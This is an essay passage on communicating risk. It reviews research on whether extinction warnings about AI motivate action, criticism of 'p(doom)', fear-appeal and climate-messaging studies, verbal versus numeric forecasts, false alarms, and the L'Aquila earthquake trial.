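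In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings don't get people to act. They take the danger of extinction seriously, and work for the Seismic Foundation and other organisations that want a public movement for AI regulation. They advise campaigning on jobs and children first, then using the resulting pressure to win rules, such as safety tests before release, that would also reduce catastrophic risks.

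The paper gives three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. It acknowledges that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI.

Its main evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20–21 October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, so they saw each message about three times. For each question, they picked the messages most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction scored lowest.

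The result is plausible and fits what Hoes and Gilardi found, but it supports a narrower claim than the paper makes. The method ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show how many people any message would move to act. The survey had no control group that saw no message, and respondents did not have to sign anything. Focus groups suggested that people who worry about their jobs seldom connect this worry with politics and feel that retraining is their own responsibility.

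Three messages are also too few to judge a theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one unpopular message about an AI therapist. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero, the middle of the scale. A single clumsy sentence could have lowered the extinction theme's score in the same way. The abstract says that extinction did worst "across all demographics", but the paper's text says it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

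Trippenbach and colleagues also raise a historical counterexample. The 1983 television film *The Day After*, about nuclear war, affected public opinion although nobody had lived through such a war. They answer that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. They may well be right, but their answer implies that extinction warnings could become more effective after a serious AI accident.

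A speaker couldn't decide what to say from even a perfect test of persuasion alone. Someone who is mainly worried about extinction and talks only about jobs may win more signatures, but the people who sign won't know they are being asked to help prevent extinction.

### Does p(doom) encourage fatalism?

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) objects to the concept of a probability of doom. He argues that the outcome depends on choices people can still make, some of which would make disaster almost inevitable and others extremely unlikely. He became frustrated after hearing people at AI companies use the term as if their own choices had no effect. He calls it a "conceptual hazard", an idea that can mislead people just by being used, and thinks its main use is marketing.

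A high probability of catastrophe does not logically imply that catastrophe is inevitable. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* notes that p(doom) is the chance that a catastrophe happens, not the chance that it is inevitable. A driving instructor who gives a pupil a 60% chance of passing has already allowed for the practice the pupil will probably do, and the pupil can raise that chance by practising more. High numbers needn't go with despair either. The explainer mentions Lina Khan, then head of the American competition regulator, who called herself an optimist and gave a figure of about 15%.

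Nielsen is more convincing about who uses the number. As with Amodei's right and wrong paths, an unconditional probability is less useful to the people who choose the path than to spectators. A bus driver who tells his passengers that there is a 10% chance of a crash today is telling them something they need to know, but he should be working out how the risk depends on his speed.

Nielsen also describes a kind of hubris in pessimism, in which people assume a problem has no solution because they don't know one. As a teenager he worried about the hole in the ozone layer, which an international treaty then largely dealt with. But his example also suggests that warnings can lead to action, since governments agreed to the treaty after scientists had warned them.

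Most experiments relevant to whether hopeless messages make people give up are about health. Kim Witte and Mike Allen reviewed this research in 2000 and found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also convinced people that they could do something effective. People who were very frightened but lacked that belief tended to react defensively, such as by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. In a larger review in 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 articles with about 27,000 participants. They found that frightening messages worked better with a statement of what people could do, but on average had some effect without one. They found no conditions in which the messages reliably backfired.

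Climate research is similarly mixed. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a test of 11 short interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message increased people's willingness to share climate information more than any other intervention did. But it didn't make them work harder at a tedious task that got real trees planted, and if anything they did less. Sharing alarming news is easy, so an audience can spread a warning widely without doing much about it. In the forum discussion that criticised YouGov's wording, a participant also pointed out that over half of young people in one survey thought climate change had doomed humanity, yet there was no matching surge in votes for Europe's green parties.

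Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding reported in 2016 that an optimistic message about progress on carbon emissions left people less worried, and so less motivated to help, than a pessimistic one. In American surveys, Jennifer Marlon and colleagues later found that people who were hopeful because they saw others acting tended to support climate policies and take part in politics, while those who trusted God or nature to solve the problem tended not to. Such surveys can't show whether the hope or the activity came first.

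A warning therefore seems more likely to lead to action if it includes something useful that the hearer can do. Such a step is hard to find for AI extinction. In his posts, Hubinger described a terrifying outcome, admitted that his company had no plan for preventing it, and gave ordinary readers nothing to try. But inventing a remedy to keep people's spirits up would be dishonest. If only governments and companies can take useful steps, a speaker can say so and name those steps.

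### When an "unlikely" event happens

An event that a forecaster rightly calls "unlikely" will sometimes occur. Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested how this affects the forecaster's reputation in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*. In the first of three experiments, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast of how likely lava was to flow 3.5 km. The forecast took one of four forms, "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)". Participants rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the volcanologist seemed, then rated the volcanologist again after learning that the lava had flowed even further.

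The volcanologist lost credibility in every group. The loss was greatest with "unlikely" alone and smallest with the number alone. Adding the number in brackets after the word didn't help much, and still did significantly worse than the number alone. Participants who had seen the number first also judged the forecast more correct than those who had seen only the word. Directionality, described earlier, is a likely reason. "Unlikely" makes people think about the lava stopping short, so they feel misled when it doesn't.

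The second experiment used a flood and a forest fire, and added a range of "10–30% likelihood". The range protected trust in the forecaster about as well as the single figure, and both did better than the word. In the third experiment, narrowing the range to 15–25% made no detectable difference. A forecaster who is unsure can therefore give a range without losing more trust than she would with a point estimate if the event occurs.

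The wording affected people's opinions but had no overall effect on whether they chose to evacuate or how much they would pay for insurance. They would pay more after the disaster, whatever the wording. Jenkins and colleagues didn't test a positive phrase such as "a small chance", which they expect would do about as well as a number. They also mention an earlier study of the reverse case, in which the format made no difference when a "likely" event failed to happen.

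### When a feared event doesn't happen

After a false alarm, people may ignore the next warning. American tornado warnings provide some evidence of this. About three-quarters of them are not followed by a tornado in the area warned. In 2009, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where more of the recent warnings had been false. A typical difference in the false-alarm rate between places was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

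People don't always react this way. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 threatened the coast and then went elsewhere. Few said that the first false alarm had influenced their decision about the second storm. Perhaps a hurricane that visibly turns aside seems like a near miss, so the warning seems less mistaken than a tornado warning followed by a quiet evening.

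Stating a probability may also soften the effect of false alarms. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided whether to treat a town's roads against ice, with advice from a forecasting system. Their decisions hardly improved when the system gave somewhat fewer false alarms, but they did improve when it added the probability of freezing. People who know the chance of freezing was 30% have less reason to feel deceived if it doesn't freeze.

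The same reasoning applies to AI, but survival is only weak evidence against a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction. Suppose a listener gives equal weight to two researchers, one who puts extinction within ten years at 10% and another who puts it at 0.1%. If everyone is still alive after ten years, she should lower the first researcher's weight from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999), or about 47%. If he had said 95%, his weight would fall to about 5%.

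Listeners judge a warning as they remember it. If they heard "10%" as "AI will kill us all by 2030", they will think the warning was wrong when 2031 arrives, and may dismiss the next one as well. A successful warning can also look false, because the disaster it helped prevent never happens.

### L'Aquila

The fear of a false alarm can also lead officials to reassure people too much. From late 2008, hundreds of small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, claimed he could predict earthquakes from radon gas. At the end of March 2009, a rumour based on his work alarmed people in the nearby town of Sulmona, but no large earthquake followed there. On 30 March, a shock of about magnitude 4 frightened people in L'Aquila.

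In March 2009, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department sent a group of experts to L'Aquila to discuss the tremors there. In a wiretapped phone call, he described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public. Before the meeting, his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said in a television interview that the scientific community had told him there was no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy. When the journalist asked whether people should relax with a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a local one.

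The explanation was wrong. Energy rises about 32-fold with each step in magnitude, so it would take roughly 2,000 shocks of magnitude 4.1 to release as much as one of magnitude 6.3. A swarm of tremors makes a large earthquake more likely. Thomas Jordan, who led the international commission that Italy set up afterwards, has written with colleagues that such short-term probabilities can vary by orders of magnitude but typically stay below 1% a day. For illustration, if the usual chance were 1 in 100,000 a day and the swarm multiplied it by 100, the chance would still be only 1 in 1,000 a day, or about 0.7% over a week.

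At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a large earthquake like the one that destroyed the city in 1703 was unlikely in the short term, though nobody could completely rule it out. This was accurate, but he didn't mention that the risk was higher than usual. The residents had mostly heard the message about wine.

Many families in L'Aquila customarily spent the night outdoors after a tremor. Two more shocks came on the evening of 5 April. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, remembered his father always taking the family outside, but he had heard the reassurances, so he and his family stayed in. At 3:32 the next morning, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake brought down their building and killed his wife and daughter. In all, 309 people died. Vittorini later told *Nature* that the old people had gone out that night, while those who trusted television and science had stayed inside.

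In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter, and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake. He convicted them over a superficial assessment of the risk and the reassurance that followed, which he linked to 29 of the deaths. Newspapers around the world nevertheless reported that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. None of the seven went to prison while they appealed. In November 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. It blamed the false reassurance on him and not on the scientists. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

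Ordering an evacuation of L'Aquila would probably have been a mistake given the evidence on 31 March. Thomas van Stiphout and colleagues calculated in 2010 that evacuating a city for such a small risk is usually not worth the cost, and recommended focusing precautions on the weakest buildings. But residents already had an easy precaution that required no order and suited a risk of less than 1%, and officials who were trying to prevent panic persuaded some of them to give it up.
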